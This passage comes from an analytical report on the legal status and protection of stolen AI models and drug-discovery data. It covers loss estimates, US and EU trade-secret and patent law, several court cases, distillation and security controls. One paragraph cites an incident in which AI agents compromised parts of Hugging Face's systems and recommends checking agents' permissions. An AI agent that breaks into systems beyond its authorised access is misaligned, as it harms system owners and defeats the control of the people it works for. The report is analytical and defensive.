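The highest estimate is 160 times the lowest. An owner deciding whether $10 million of extra security would have been worth the money would reach opposite conclusions at the two ends of the range. Using a middle figure does not help much, because the result depends on how the middle is calculated. The midpoint of the range is about $20 million, but the midpoints of the two inputs, 10.5% and 22.5%, give about $12 million.

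The $500 million is uncertain as well. It is the value, before the cost of trials, of a drug that has a one in ten chance of reaching launch and would be worth $5 billion at that point, in today's money. At the FDA's general odds of 6% to 7% for a drug entering phase 1, the programme is worth only $300 million to $350 million, and every figure in the table falls by 30% to 40%.

An expected loss is also an average over very different outcomes. With these inputs, the owner has an 80% to 99% chance of losing nothing, but loses between $25 million and $200 million if a rival uses the data. A company that sets aside $5 million for the theft will therefore almost certainly have set aside too much or too little.

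Better information about rivals would narrow the range of estimates most, because the chance that a rival uses what was stolen varies by a factor of 20 and the share of value lost varies by a factor of eight. But owners can rarely get this information, because a rival that uses stolen data to avoid failed experiments leaves little evidence.

### What a ransom demand measures

FulcrumSec's $25 million demand falls within the range of this example, but it is not an estimate of Novo Nordisk's loss. The group asked for the money in exchange for keeping personal data, source code and research files private, so nobody can tell how much of it was for the models. Novo Nordisk refused to pay, so the sum is not a sale price either. Even a paid ransom would mainly reflect how much the victim feared publication.

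Other sums in the case fit this view. FulcrumSec later mentioned a few million dollars as the price to a laboratory in Suzhou, far less than it had asked of the owner. TheUSERS007 demanded twice as much as FulcrumSec for what was apparently a smaller theft.

### Damages in US civil courts

Courts must settle on a single figure for damages. US federal law offers several ways to calculate it once an owner proves that someone has misappropriated a trade secret. PolicyRisk's *§1836 Civil proceedings* summarises them as money for actual loss, for unjust gain, or for a reasonable royalty. A court may add up to twice the award if the theft was wilful and malicious.

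Actual loss is what the owner lost, usually profits on sales that went to the taker. Unjust enrichment is what the taker gained, which may be its profits or the development costs it avoided. A reasonable royalty is a hypothetical market price, the fee the two sides would have agreed for a licence. To set it, the court has to ignore Arrow's paradox and assume that both sides knew what they were bargaining over.

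Federal appeals courts disagree about awarding avoided development costs as damages. In a dispute between two suppliers of health-insurance software, a jury awarded TriZetto nearly $285 million based on the costs Syntel had avoided. In 2023 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled that federal law did not allow such an award on the facts of the case. Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?* reports that a new trial on damages ended with $70 million for lost profits.

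The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, took the opposite view in a case that Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) brought against Tata Consultancy Services. It held that CSC could recover the development costs Tata had avoided without showing harm beyond its actual losses. According to Faegre Drinker's *Fifth Circuit Provides Guidance on Damages and Injunctive Relief Under the DTSA* (2025), the jury awarded $56 million for those avoided costs, and the trial court added $112 million as punishment. In 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, so the disagreement remains.

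Yoo (2026) defends the principle behind the Second Circuit's ruling in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, arguing that unjust enrichment should compensate owners without overcompensating them. An owner that has lost nothing and still has its secret would otherwise receive a windfall. One objection is that a taker who pays nothing keeps the savings from its own wrongdoing. In the table of invented figures above, the rival working on another disease saves $10 million and costs the owner nothing. The Fifth Circuit's approach would let the owner claim the $10 million, while the Second Circuit's might limit it to a royalty.

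Avoided cost depends on who took the secret. In an earlier case against Tata, the health-records company Epic Systems based its claim on the research costs Tata had saved. ABA's *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (2026) describes how Tata's expert argued for a reduction of 30% to 40% because labour was cheaper overseas, where Tata is based. The trial court awarded $140 million on this evidence, and the Seventh Circuit upheld that part of the award. By the same reasoning, a rival that uses AI agents for much of its research may avoid less cost than one that relies on staff.

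An owner's past licence prices do not cap the damages it can claim for stolen trade secrets. In May 2026 the Federal Circuit ruled on Versata Software's case against Ford, where the trial court had wiped out a jury's $22 million trade secret award. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Circuit Allows Trade Secret Damages That District Court Rejected* reports that the appeals court ordered a new trial on damages because judges may not categorically limit an owner to what it has charged for licences. Crouch (2026), in *The Unjust Enrichment Option*, concludes that an owner willing to license its secret can still claim the taker's gain instead. This helps a drug company that once licensed part of its data cheaply to a university or research partner.

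Courts may also limit damages to the taker's head start, meaning the time the theft saved it. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* explains that in *ams-OSRAM v. Renesas* the Federal Circuit tied this period to when the taker could have reverse-engineered the secret, even if it did so later. Chemists can analyse a drug once it is on sale, so a head start from knowing its structure has a natural end. Nobody can reverse-engineer a failed compound that the owner never sold or published, so the head start from negative results is much harder to measure.

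Valuing stolen items only as a group is risky. *Trinseo v. Kellogg Brown & Root*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in 2026, concerned ten alleged trade secrets. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that Trinseo's damages calculation assumed the defendant had taken all ten and did not value them separately. The jury found that only four were trade secrets, which left no way to work out the right amount. The trial judge threw out the $75 million verdict, and the Fifth Circuit agreed. An owner that lost dozens of models and datasets, as Novo Nordisk may have, would be wise to value each one separately.

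### Intended loss in the case of Yu Xue

Judges in US criminal cases also need a figure because the sentencing guidelines recommend longer prison terms for larger losses, with the greatest increase for losses above $550 million. The guidelines are advisory, but judges have to calculate the recommended range before sentencing.

While working at a GSK research site in Pennsylvania, Xue founded a company called Renopharma with Tao Li and others, and sent them about 200 GSK documents, some containing trade secrets. The documents covered an antibody against cancer, three sets of standard procedures for developing antibodies and similar products, and about a dozen products in development. A defence expert testified that much of the information was already available in textbooks or GSK's patent applications. By the time of the arrests, Renopharma had made no profit and had not developed any product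 with the information.

In *United States v. Xue* (2020), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, both sides agreed that GSK's actual loss was zero. The federal sentencing guidelines also count intended loss, which they define as monetary harm that the defendant "purposely sought to inflict". Prosecutors tried to prove it with the cost of developing the information and its fair market value. The judge rejected both figures because they didn't show how much the defendants had meant GSK to lose. He acknowledged that the outcome "may seem discomforting" and set the loss at $0.

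The ruling greatly reduced the recommended sentences. With the prosecution's loss figure, the guidelines would have recommended life imprisonment for both defendants, although their plea agreements capped the terms at ten years for Xue and seven for Li. With a loss of zero, the guidelines recommended 12 to 18 months for Xue and 10 to 16 months for Li. Xue received eight months and Li the 59 days he had already served.

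Prosecutors appealed and lost. They argued that stealing a trade secret harms the owner by ending its exclusive control and showing others that it cannot protect its secrets. Chagares held that such harms are not monetary in themselves, and that a risk of lost sales does not prove that a defendant intended to cause them. The opinion follows a 2016 ruling in which the Seventh Circuit overturned the sentence of a man who had stolen files from the trading algorithms of two financial firms. The trial judge had counted the cost of developing the algorithms as the loss, without evidence that the man meant to cause a loss that large.

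GSK did not recover any money through the criminal case either. Fierce Pharma's *GlaxoSmithKline gets no payday from high-profile trade-secrets theft case* reports that the judge refused to order restitution, including for nearly $400,000 in legal expenses.

Neither court found that the documents were worthless. The appeals court said the trial judge did not need to value the secrets once prosecutors had failed to prove that the defendants intended to cause monetary loss. It also left open the possibility of a different result in other cases. The defence itself suggested that publishing secrets online for others to copy, or using them to compete directly, might support a finding of intended loss. FulcrumSec says it published Novo Nordisk's files to deter future victims from refusing to pay, which looks much more like an intention to cause harm than anything the court found in Xue's case.

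The same argument came up in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. At trial, prosecutors said the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. They described Ding's potential gain in terms of the time and money Google had spent.

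Ding's lawyers replied that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show he intended financial harm. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that they also cited the judge's earlier finding that he never used the documents to build a product. In September 2026, Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reported a sentence of one day less than 12 months, a $25,000 fine and restitution of just over $189,000. The restitution is a very small fraction of what Google spent on the technology.

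### CreateAI v. Bot Auto and outdated know-how

Stolen know-how can also lose its value to whoever took it, even while it remains secret. CreateAI, formerly TuSimple, developed self-driving trucks in the United States before winding down that business and moving into entertainment. Its former chief executive founded Bot Auto, which continued to develop such trucks. CreateAI accused Bot Auto of taking its technology and asked for a temporary injunction, which would have barred Bot Auto from using the technology until trial. The trial court refused, and a Texas appeals court upheld that decision on 15 September 2026.

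One of the alleged secrets was a system for labelling road images. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, explains that CreateAI relied on several convolutional neural networks, an older type of image model. Workers had to mark objects and hazards in images from thousands of miles of driving to teach the networks to recognise them. Bot Auto used a single transformer, a newer type of network that can learn much more from unlabelled data. The court's opinion, as quoted by the Texas legal blog 600 Commerce, refers to evidence that CreateAI's labelling conventions "are of no use to Bot Auto".

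Some of this evidence came from Bot Auto's founder, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. Brown points out that the court was reviewing a preliminary decision on limited evidence and did not hold that outdated technology loses its legal protection. The court also had other reasons for refusing the injunction, including that CreateAI had already shown investors the positions and types of the sensors it claimed as secret.

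An owner that offers licences to establish a market price may find it harder to persuade a court to stop the taker from using the secret. Courts usually grant a temporary injunction only if money could not repair the harm later. Bot Auto (2025) argued in its brief that CreateAI was trying to license the alleged secrets, so money would be enough. According to 600 Commerce, the court also questioned whether there was evidence of harm that a reasonable royalty could not cover.

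The labelling dispute also shows that owner's cost and avoided cost can differ. CreateAI spent heavily on labelling, but if Bot Auto's account is right, Bot Auto would never have done that work, so having the labelling system saved it nothing.

Drug-discovery assets probably lose value at different rates. Weights and pipeline code are often tied to one type of model, so a better design can make them obsolete within months. Assay results last longer because they don't depend on the model. If a sound experiment showed that a compound damaged liver cells, a company can still use that result to train its next model. A valuer who assigns a single useful life to everything stolen will probably overvalue the models or undervalue the assay results.

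## What the law protects and what a leak destroys

Trade-secret law covers most of what is in a stolen research archive, but only while the contents stay secret, and no single legal right covers all of it. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are turning to trade-secret suits because competition for AI engineers is fierce and AI has little other intellectual property protection.

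### Rights in weights, data and molecules

| Asset | Trade secret | Patent | Copyright | EU database right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, while secret | Not the numbers, but sometimes a training method or technical use | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Training data | Yes, including a secret collection of public records | No | Only a creative selection or arrangement | Possible |
| Structures | Yes, until published | Yes, if the compound is new, inventive and useful | No | Possible for a whole collection |
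| Assay results | Yes, including failures | No, though they can support a patent on a compound | Not the measurements | Disputed |

A contract can cover all four, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. A company can sue for breach of contract if a partner breaks a data agreement, but it has no contract claim against a burglar.

A patent on a compound is the strongest of these rights because it also applies to a rival that finds the same molecule independently, but it requires a human inventor. Sequeira and Tsang explain in *What is the IP Risk Profile in AI Drug Discovery?* that under US law, conceiving a compound means having both its structure and a workable way to make it. They warn that a company takes more risk if a model picks the molecules and robots test them. In November 2025, the US patent office replaced the guidance they quote, but it still requires a person to have conceived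 the invention. A company that cannot name such a person can protect the compound only by keeping it secret, so a leak would harm the company more.

Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights. Developers choose the architecture, data and training settings, and US law defines a computer program broadly, as instructions used directly or indirectly in a computer to bring about a result. But an optimisation program sets each weight, and US copyright requires a human author. Companies still use copyright despite the dispute. After Meta's language model leaked in 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub removed a tool for downloading the weights without a court deciding who owned them. Copyright in the surrounding code and documents is much less controversial.

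The EU database right belongs to makers based in the EU that have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. It lasts 15 years and has no US equivalent. In a 2004 case about lists of horse races, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data does not count toward that investment. A drug company could answer that an assay measures a property the molecule already had, so its laboratory obtains the data rather than creating it. The EU's Data Act is another obstacle, because it excludes data generated by connected products from the database right, and those products may include networked laboratory instruments.

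### The elements of a trade-secret claim

The main US civil statute on trade secrets is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, from the same year, sets a minimum level of protection that each member state has to put into its own law. An owner has to prove much the same things under both.

| Element | US Act | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it by proper means | People who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it |
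| Value | Actual or potential economic value that comes from secrecy | Commercial value because it is secret |
| Protection | Reasonable measures | Reasonable steps under the circumstances |
| Wrongful conduct | Acquiring the secret by improper means, or using or disclosing it without consent in breach of a duty or knowing its source | Unauthorised access or copying, other dishonest commercial conduct, or use or disclosure that breaches a duty |
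| Other | A link to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | Set by national law |

Suppose thieves copy a toxicity predictor that a drug company fine-tuned from a public model. The public weights are not secret, but the company's changes to them are. Those changes stay secret even if customers can query the model, as long as nobody can readily work them out from the answers. A catalogue compound in the training data is not secret, but the fact that the company tested it, and the result, may be.

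The predictor has value because rivals do not have it, and failed experiments can meet this requirement too. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most US state laws, gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. The chemist who remembers that a series damaged liver cells may therefore know a trade secret. However, the Directive leaves employees free to use experience and skills they acquired honestly in their normal work, and the US Act does not let a court bar someone from a job merely because of what they know. A former employer would have a better case over a list of remembered structures than over a general sense that one type of molecule tends to be toxic.

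Both systems treat breaking into a server or breaching a duty to keep the information secret as improper. Independent discovery is lawful. Reverse engineering is generally lawful too, but the Directive protects someone who reverse-engineers a product in their possession only if they have no valid legal duty not to.

### An access key in public web code

FulcrumSec's unconfirmed story of an exposed access token is a good test of what counts as reasonable steps. Suppose a company leaves an access token in the code of a public web page, and an intruder uses it to get into the company's software, finds passwords there and copies the company's models.

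The company would argue that the law does not require perfect security. In *E. I. du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a DuPont chemical plant under construction. A US appeals court held that DuPont did not have to put a temporary roof over the site to keep its process secret. Publishing a key is a serious mistake, but it does not make the models public. The company could also show that staff signed confidentiality agreements, that the models were behind a login, and that anyone who found the key would have known it was not meant for them.

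A defendant would reply that tools for finding exposed keys are cheap compared with the value of the models, and that the company made matters worse by storing more passwords in its code. The defendant might also ask how long the key had worked, whether one login gave access to everything and whether anyone monitored for large downloads.

A court would probably side with the company if the key was an isolated mistake in an otherwise sensible system. The company's position would be much weaker if it knew about the exposed key and left it working. FulcrumSec claims that Novo Nordisk detected the key on GitHub after about two weeks, and that the group stayed inside its systems for two months after that. If true, this could matter more than the original mistake. If the web page had let any visitor download the models without a key, the models might no longer have been secret.

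In *Protecting Trade Secrets When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Nealon advises companies updating their trade-secret protection to also check the permissions and technical limits of AI agents, software that acts on their behalf. He cites an incident in which AI agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, and notes that courts have given little clear guidance on liability.

### Economic espionage and trade-secret theft

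The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes that can involve the same files. For trade-secret theft, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically from the secret, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. For economic espionage, they must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one, whether or not the benefit was economic.

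Selling a secret to a Chinese company counts as espionage only if there is evidence of a link to the Chinese government. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, and each theft count up to 10 years and $250,000, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The EU Directive covers only civil claims and leaves criminal penalties to national law.

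### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began copying files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was recruiting him. He took thousands of pages about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large models, so the case concerned technical know-how rather than model weights. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

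A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024, and a second indictment in February 2025 expanded the charges. He eventually faced 14 counts, one of theft and one of espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. Before the trial, he argued that the espionage charges could not stand because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the statute contains no such requirement. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on every count.

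Chhabria later upheld only half of the verdict. In June he refused to overturn the theft convictions or order a new trial, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government. At most, the evidence suggested that in the last months of 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors had dated most of the copying earlier, to between May 2022 and April 2023. The two rulings are consistent because espionage requires the thief to intend or know that a government will benefit, even if that government did not commission the theft.

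Consecutive maximum sentences on all 14 counts would have totalled 175 years, and the acquittal removed 105 of those years. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release, restitution and a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, a tenth of the figure in Business Today. Miller's account is more reliable because it comes from a specialist legal news service.

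The Justice Department is appealing the decision to overturn the espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. If the government wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdict without another trial. But The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the standard is demanding. Chhabria ruled that no reasonable jury could have found the necessary intent on this evidence.

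### Suits over departing staff

A company that sues a rival over a former employee must show what the rival itself did. Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, accusing him of taking confidential files, and separately sued OpenAI the next month. Li denies wrongdoing. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the OpenAI suit in February 2026 and permanently dismissed the second in June.

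The second version focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI said OpenAI wanted to learn about Grok 4, a model xAI released in July 2025, and about training techniques Li understood. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have. She wrote that employers would otherwise risk liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work". OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained xAI's secrets.

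Apple's suit against OpenAI has gone further, although it concerns consumer hardware, not models. Apple filed it on 10 July 2026 and also named two former employees as defendants. OpenAI says it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit, and the defendants agreed to a forensic inspection, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). Apple later said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* quotes Apple as calling this "misappropriation at the organizational level".

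In October the judge ordered OpenAI to produce some documents early and called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. Later that month, AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported a further order covering employees' devices and OpenAI's recruitment practices. These orders help Apple gather evidence but are not findings that OpenAI took anything. OpenAI has accused one of its former employees of giving Apple files about an unreleased AI product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*, and may bring counterclaims.

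Suits like these have spread beyond the largest developers. In 2025 the data supplier Scale AI sued its competitor Mercor, and the software company Palantir sued former employees who had joined the start-up Percepta. Most of these disputes concern documents and know-how, as Ding's case did. Courts have not yet issued a comparable body of decisions on the theft of a model's complete weights.

### After publication

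Once information becomes generally known, it stops being a trade secret, even if a thief published it. The owner can still seek damages from the thief for destroying the secret, but cannot make the information secret again.

Information posted online may still be a trade secret if it has not become generally known. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court considered leaked code for unlocking DVDs. It accepted that a secret could survive a posting that was obscure, brief or otherwise limited, but found that this code had already spread too widely. The EU test similarly depends on what people in the relevant field know or can readily find.

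Novo Nordisk would struggle to show that FulcrumSec's whole Stage 2 release was obscure, because the trade press covered it and the people most able to use the files work for other drug companies. Novo Nordisk would have a better argument that a single assay file deep in a terabyte of data was obscure, at least until somebody found and discussed it. Anything FulcrumSec held back can remain secret. Quickly asking websites to remove copies would limit the spread and give a court evidence that the company took reasonable steps to protect its secrets.

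Whether a third party may use a leaked model depends largely on whether the model is still a trade secret. Suppose a rival downloads one of the released models and uses it to rank its own compounds. If the model is still a trade secret, this is unlawful in the United States and the EU, because the rival knows or should know that the model was stolen. If the model has become generally known, a trade-secret claim will probably fail even though the rival knew its source, so people who use models from the most damaging leaks face the least trade-secret risk.

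A rival would be unwise to rely on this, because it cannot be sure how a court would classify the model, and publication does not end the owner's patents or its copyright in the accompanying code. Someone who buys a stolen model in good faith is in a better position, but can become liable for continuing to use it after learning that it was stolen. In limited circumstances, courts in both systems can let such a buyer keep using the secret in return for payment.

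### A leaked structure and a later patent

A leak can also prevent the owner from patenting an invention if it has not yet filed an application. An invention has to be new compared with the prior art, which is broadly everything public before the relevant filing date. A structure on a leak site can count as prior art if interested people could find it and a chemist could have made the compound. The leak does not count as prior art against an application filed before it, or against later applications in other countries that validly claim that filing date as their priority date.

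Both the United States and Europe make an exception for stolen inventions, but they measure the time limit from different dates. Under US law, a disclosure by someone who obtained the invention directly or indirectly from the inventor does not count against a patent application if it occurred no more than one year before the effective filing date. That date can be the priority date of an earlier foreign application. Under Article 55 of the European Patent Convention, a disclosure that results from an "evident abuse" against the applicant is disregarded only if it occurred no more than six months before the European application was actually filed. The European Patent Office's highest appeal board confirmed in 2000 that an earlier priority date does not extend this period.

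Suppose that FulcrumSec's release of 16 June 2026 contained the structure of a compound for which Novo Nordisk had not yet filed a patent application. It is not publicly known whether it did. Suppose also that Novo Nordisk first files in Denmark on 1 December 2026, then in the United States and at the European Patent Office on 1 December 2027, claiming the Danish filing date.

| | United States | European Patent Office |
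|---|---|---|
| Date that counts for the exception | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2027 |
| Time since the leak | Five and a half months | Seventeen and a half months |
| Does the leak count against the patent? | No | Yes |
| Last safe date | 16 June 2027 for the first application | 16 December 2026 for the European application itself |

The company could avoid the European problem by filing there directly by 16 December 2026, or by filing an international application that covers Europe. It would also have to prove the abuse. The office's appeal boards look at the state of mind of whoever disclosed the invention, so an accidental publication may not qualify as abuse, but publishing stolen files to punish a company for refusing to pay almost certainly would.

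Filing quickly has drawbacks. If FulcrumSec really took data on 41,000 compounds, the company it stole from could not sensibly seek separate patents on all of them within six months, and many will lack the test results needed to support an application. Each filing also starts the patent's 20-year term before the company knows whether it has a useful drug. The US exception covers the leaked compound but not a new variant that a rival invents and publishes after reading the leak. However, the rival cannot validly patent the leaked compound as its own invention.

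### The legal status of distillation

The law is less clear on copying a model through its answers, known as distillation, than on copying its files. Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026), a Polish news report, also contrasts distillation with ordinary trade-secret theft. The simplest claim is breach of contract, because developers' terms usually forbid customers from training competing models on outputs. But the developer has to trace a fake account to a company it can sue, and a US court may find that copyright law overrides the contract. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's contract claims against the data collector Bright Data on that ground, because X was trying to control the copying of posts its users owned.

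The best argument for a trade-secret claim comes from *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife sold access to a database of insurance prices, and anyone could request individual quotes online. The defendants had a hacker collect more than 43 million of them automatically. The Eleventh Circuit held that a large enough collection could amount to misappropriation even though each quote was public. An AI developer could make the same argument about millions of conversations with its model.

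The comparison with Compulife is limited because the defendants there were reconstructing part of the database behind the quotes, while a student model learns to behave like its teacher without recovering the teacher's weights. US law also generally permits reverse engineering. Contract terms may matter more in the EU, where the Directive protects reverse engineering only if the person has no valid duty to refrain from it. A claim would be strongest over reasoning traces that the developer deliberately hides from customers.

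Copyright is a weaker basis for a claim because developers' terms often give customers whatever rights exist in the answers, and copyright does not protect the abilities a student model acquires. Laws against computer intrusion are more promising if the company evaded a ban. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that a company had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation by continuing after Facebook told it to stop and blocked it. However, the US Supreme Court read the same statute narrowly in 2021, and breaking terms of use is not enough by itself.

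Anthropic's accusations about fake accounts therefore give it a better legal argument than the copying alone would. Courts appear not to have decided yet whether distilling a rival's model without permission breaches anything beyond the contract.

### Obstacles to enforcement

A lawsuit is of limited use if the owner can't identify the attacker, and FulcrumSec and TheUSERS007 are only aliases. A company can sue unidentified people and ask a court to order internet firms to reveal who used an account, but careful attackers use stolen or false identities. A ruling against an alias can help get copies taken down, but it will rarely produce money.

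Prosecutors may identify foreign defendants and still be unable to enforce the law against them. In July 2026 US prosecutors dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group accused of conspiring to steal DuPont's process for making a white pigment. Walter Liew, an American contractor in the case, was in the United States and received a 15-year sentence in 2014. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* concludes that a criminal court is often "the hardest and most resource intensive place to obtain a result".

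The US government has begun to use sanctions against people and companies that courts cannot reach. In February 2026 it imposed the first sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property theft, according to Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. On 19 October it sanctioned five Chinese companies over the Ding case, including his start-up Zhisuan and its seed investor, MiraclePlus. ABC News reports that the State Department accused Zhisuan of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from significant trade-secret theft. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. Sanctions can make it hard for a company to do business with Americans, but they do not recover the files or compensate Google.

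The owner has to prove that one model descends from another, even against a rival in the same city. A thief can continue training stolen weights until few of the original numbers remain, or use the stolen model to train a student with a different architecture. Changing the model's appearance is not a defence, and the EU Directive also covers products that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. *One narrow but fast-growing scenario* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a report written by the AI model Claude, suggests that the harder question is "can we detect it and prove the derivation?"

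The rival usually holds the evidence that would answer this question, such as its weights, training logs and internal messages. A US court can order the rival to produce it, but the owner first needs enough facts to keep its claim from being dismissed, and xAI did not have them.

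## Protecting models and compound data that must stay in use

A company could protect its models and compound data well by keeping them on a disconnected computer in a locked room, but it would then get little use from them. Chemists need to look up structures, data scientists need to train on whole collections, and partners need results. Each use adds an account, a copy or a network connection that a thief might exploit. *kMoL*, a paper that presents open-source software for joint training, describes data security and collaboration in drug research as "constantly at odds". Many companies give up the collaboration, and according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, they are often unwilling to share even failed compounds.

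### Copies, keys and encryption

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops. Thiergart expected them to move towards storing weights only in data centres. Someone who stole or hacked a laptop would then not get the model.

A company can also restrict compound data by project, so that a chemist working on diabetes sees only the results for diabetes targets. This limits what a dishonest employee or a stolen password can expose. But a property predictor usually works better if it is trained on data from every project, so the people and programs that train it need access to the whole collection. Thiergart warned that the strict compartments used in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

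Programs usually identify themselves with a key or token, and a leaked key works for anyone who finds it. A company can reduce the damage by issuing keys that expire after an hour or so. It can also scan its code and websites for exposed keys and cancel any it finds. The group FulcrumSec says it started with a token exposed on a Novo Nordisk website. If that is true, both measures would have helped the company. Neither measure stops an intruder who controls an employee's computer, because the intruder can use it to request a new key whenever the old one expires.

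Encryption at rest scrambles files stored on a disk, which protects the data if a drive is stolen or a backup is lost. But the system decrypts the files for anyone who logs in with a valid password, including a thief. Encryption at rest therefore works best for files that nobody needs to open. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" a research prototype. It could do this with little disruption because it had never planned to release the model.

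Confidential computing keeps a model and data encrypted in memory while they are in use. A special processor decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. Before releasing the decryption key, the owner's system checks a report, signed by the processor, that identifies the software running in that area. This is most useful to a company that rents computers or runs its model at a partner's site. It doesn't stop the approved software from answering a thief who has a valid login, and someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat it. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers extracted keys from several such processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

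Some cryptographic methods remove the need to trust the hardware by computing on data that stays encrypted throughout. In *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues considered these methods less practical for large datasets because they need so much extra computing.

### What an egress limit can stop

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. The company sends all outgoing traffic through one connection and restricts its speed. The time a thief needs to copy a file out is

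time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 / speed in bits per second

At 1 megabit per second, sending out the 1.06 terabytes of AI files that FulcrumSec claims to have taken would take about 98 days (1.06 × 10¹² × 8 / 10⁶ ≈ 8.5 million seconds). The same connection carries 125,000 characters of text per second, which is plenty for the answers of a model that only a company's own scientists use.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
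|---|---|---|
| FulcrumSec's claimed models and datasets | 1.06 terabytes | 98 days |
| The NovoPert checkpoint | 16.7 gigabytes | 37 hours |
| OpenFold3, an open model of protein structure | 1.5 gigabytes | 3.3 hours |
| Two million structures at 50 bytes each | 100 megabytes | 13 minutes |
| A chemical language model with ten million weights | 40 megabytes | 5 minutes |

The OpenFold3 figure assumes four bytes for each of the 368 million weights listed in NVIDIA's *Model Overview*.

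For a leading general-purpose model, whose weights run to terabytes, the limit gives a security team weeks to notice the theft, but this helps only if someone is looking. FulcrumSec says it was inside Novo Nordisk's systems for about 75 days. In that time, a thief could copy 810 gigabytes through this connection, about three quarters of the AI files.

A thief would finish copying compound data before anyone could react. The ten companies in MELLODDY, the federated learning project, hold about two million structures each on average. Oldenhof and colleagues report that these companies contributed about 100 million results from assays that test each compound at several concentrations. At an assumed 20 bytes per result, one company's average share would take only another 27 minutes to copy. A thief could shorten these times by compressing the files.

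For two million structures to also take 98 days to transfer, the company would have to slow the connection to about 12 characters per second, and its chemists could hardly work at that speed. An egress limit therefore protects very large models well but does little for compound data or small chemical models.

### Query limits and monitoring

A company that lets outsiders query a model can limit the number of queries from each account. This makes distillation slower and more expensive, because a student model needs many answers. But a rival can spread its queries over many accounts. The accounts in Anthropic's February accusations averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A limit low enough to stop them would also have stopped many ordinary customers. Query limits do even less against membership inference, which may need only one answer per molecule.

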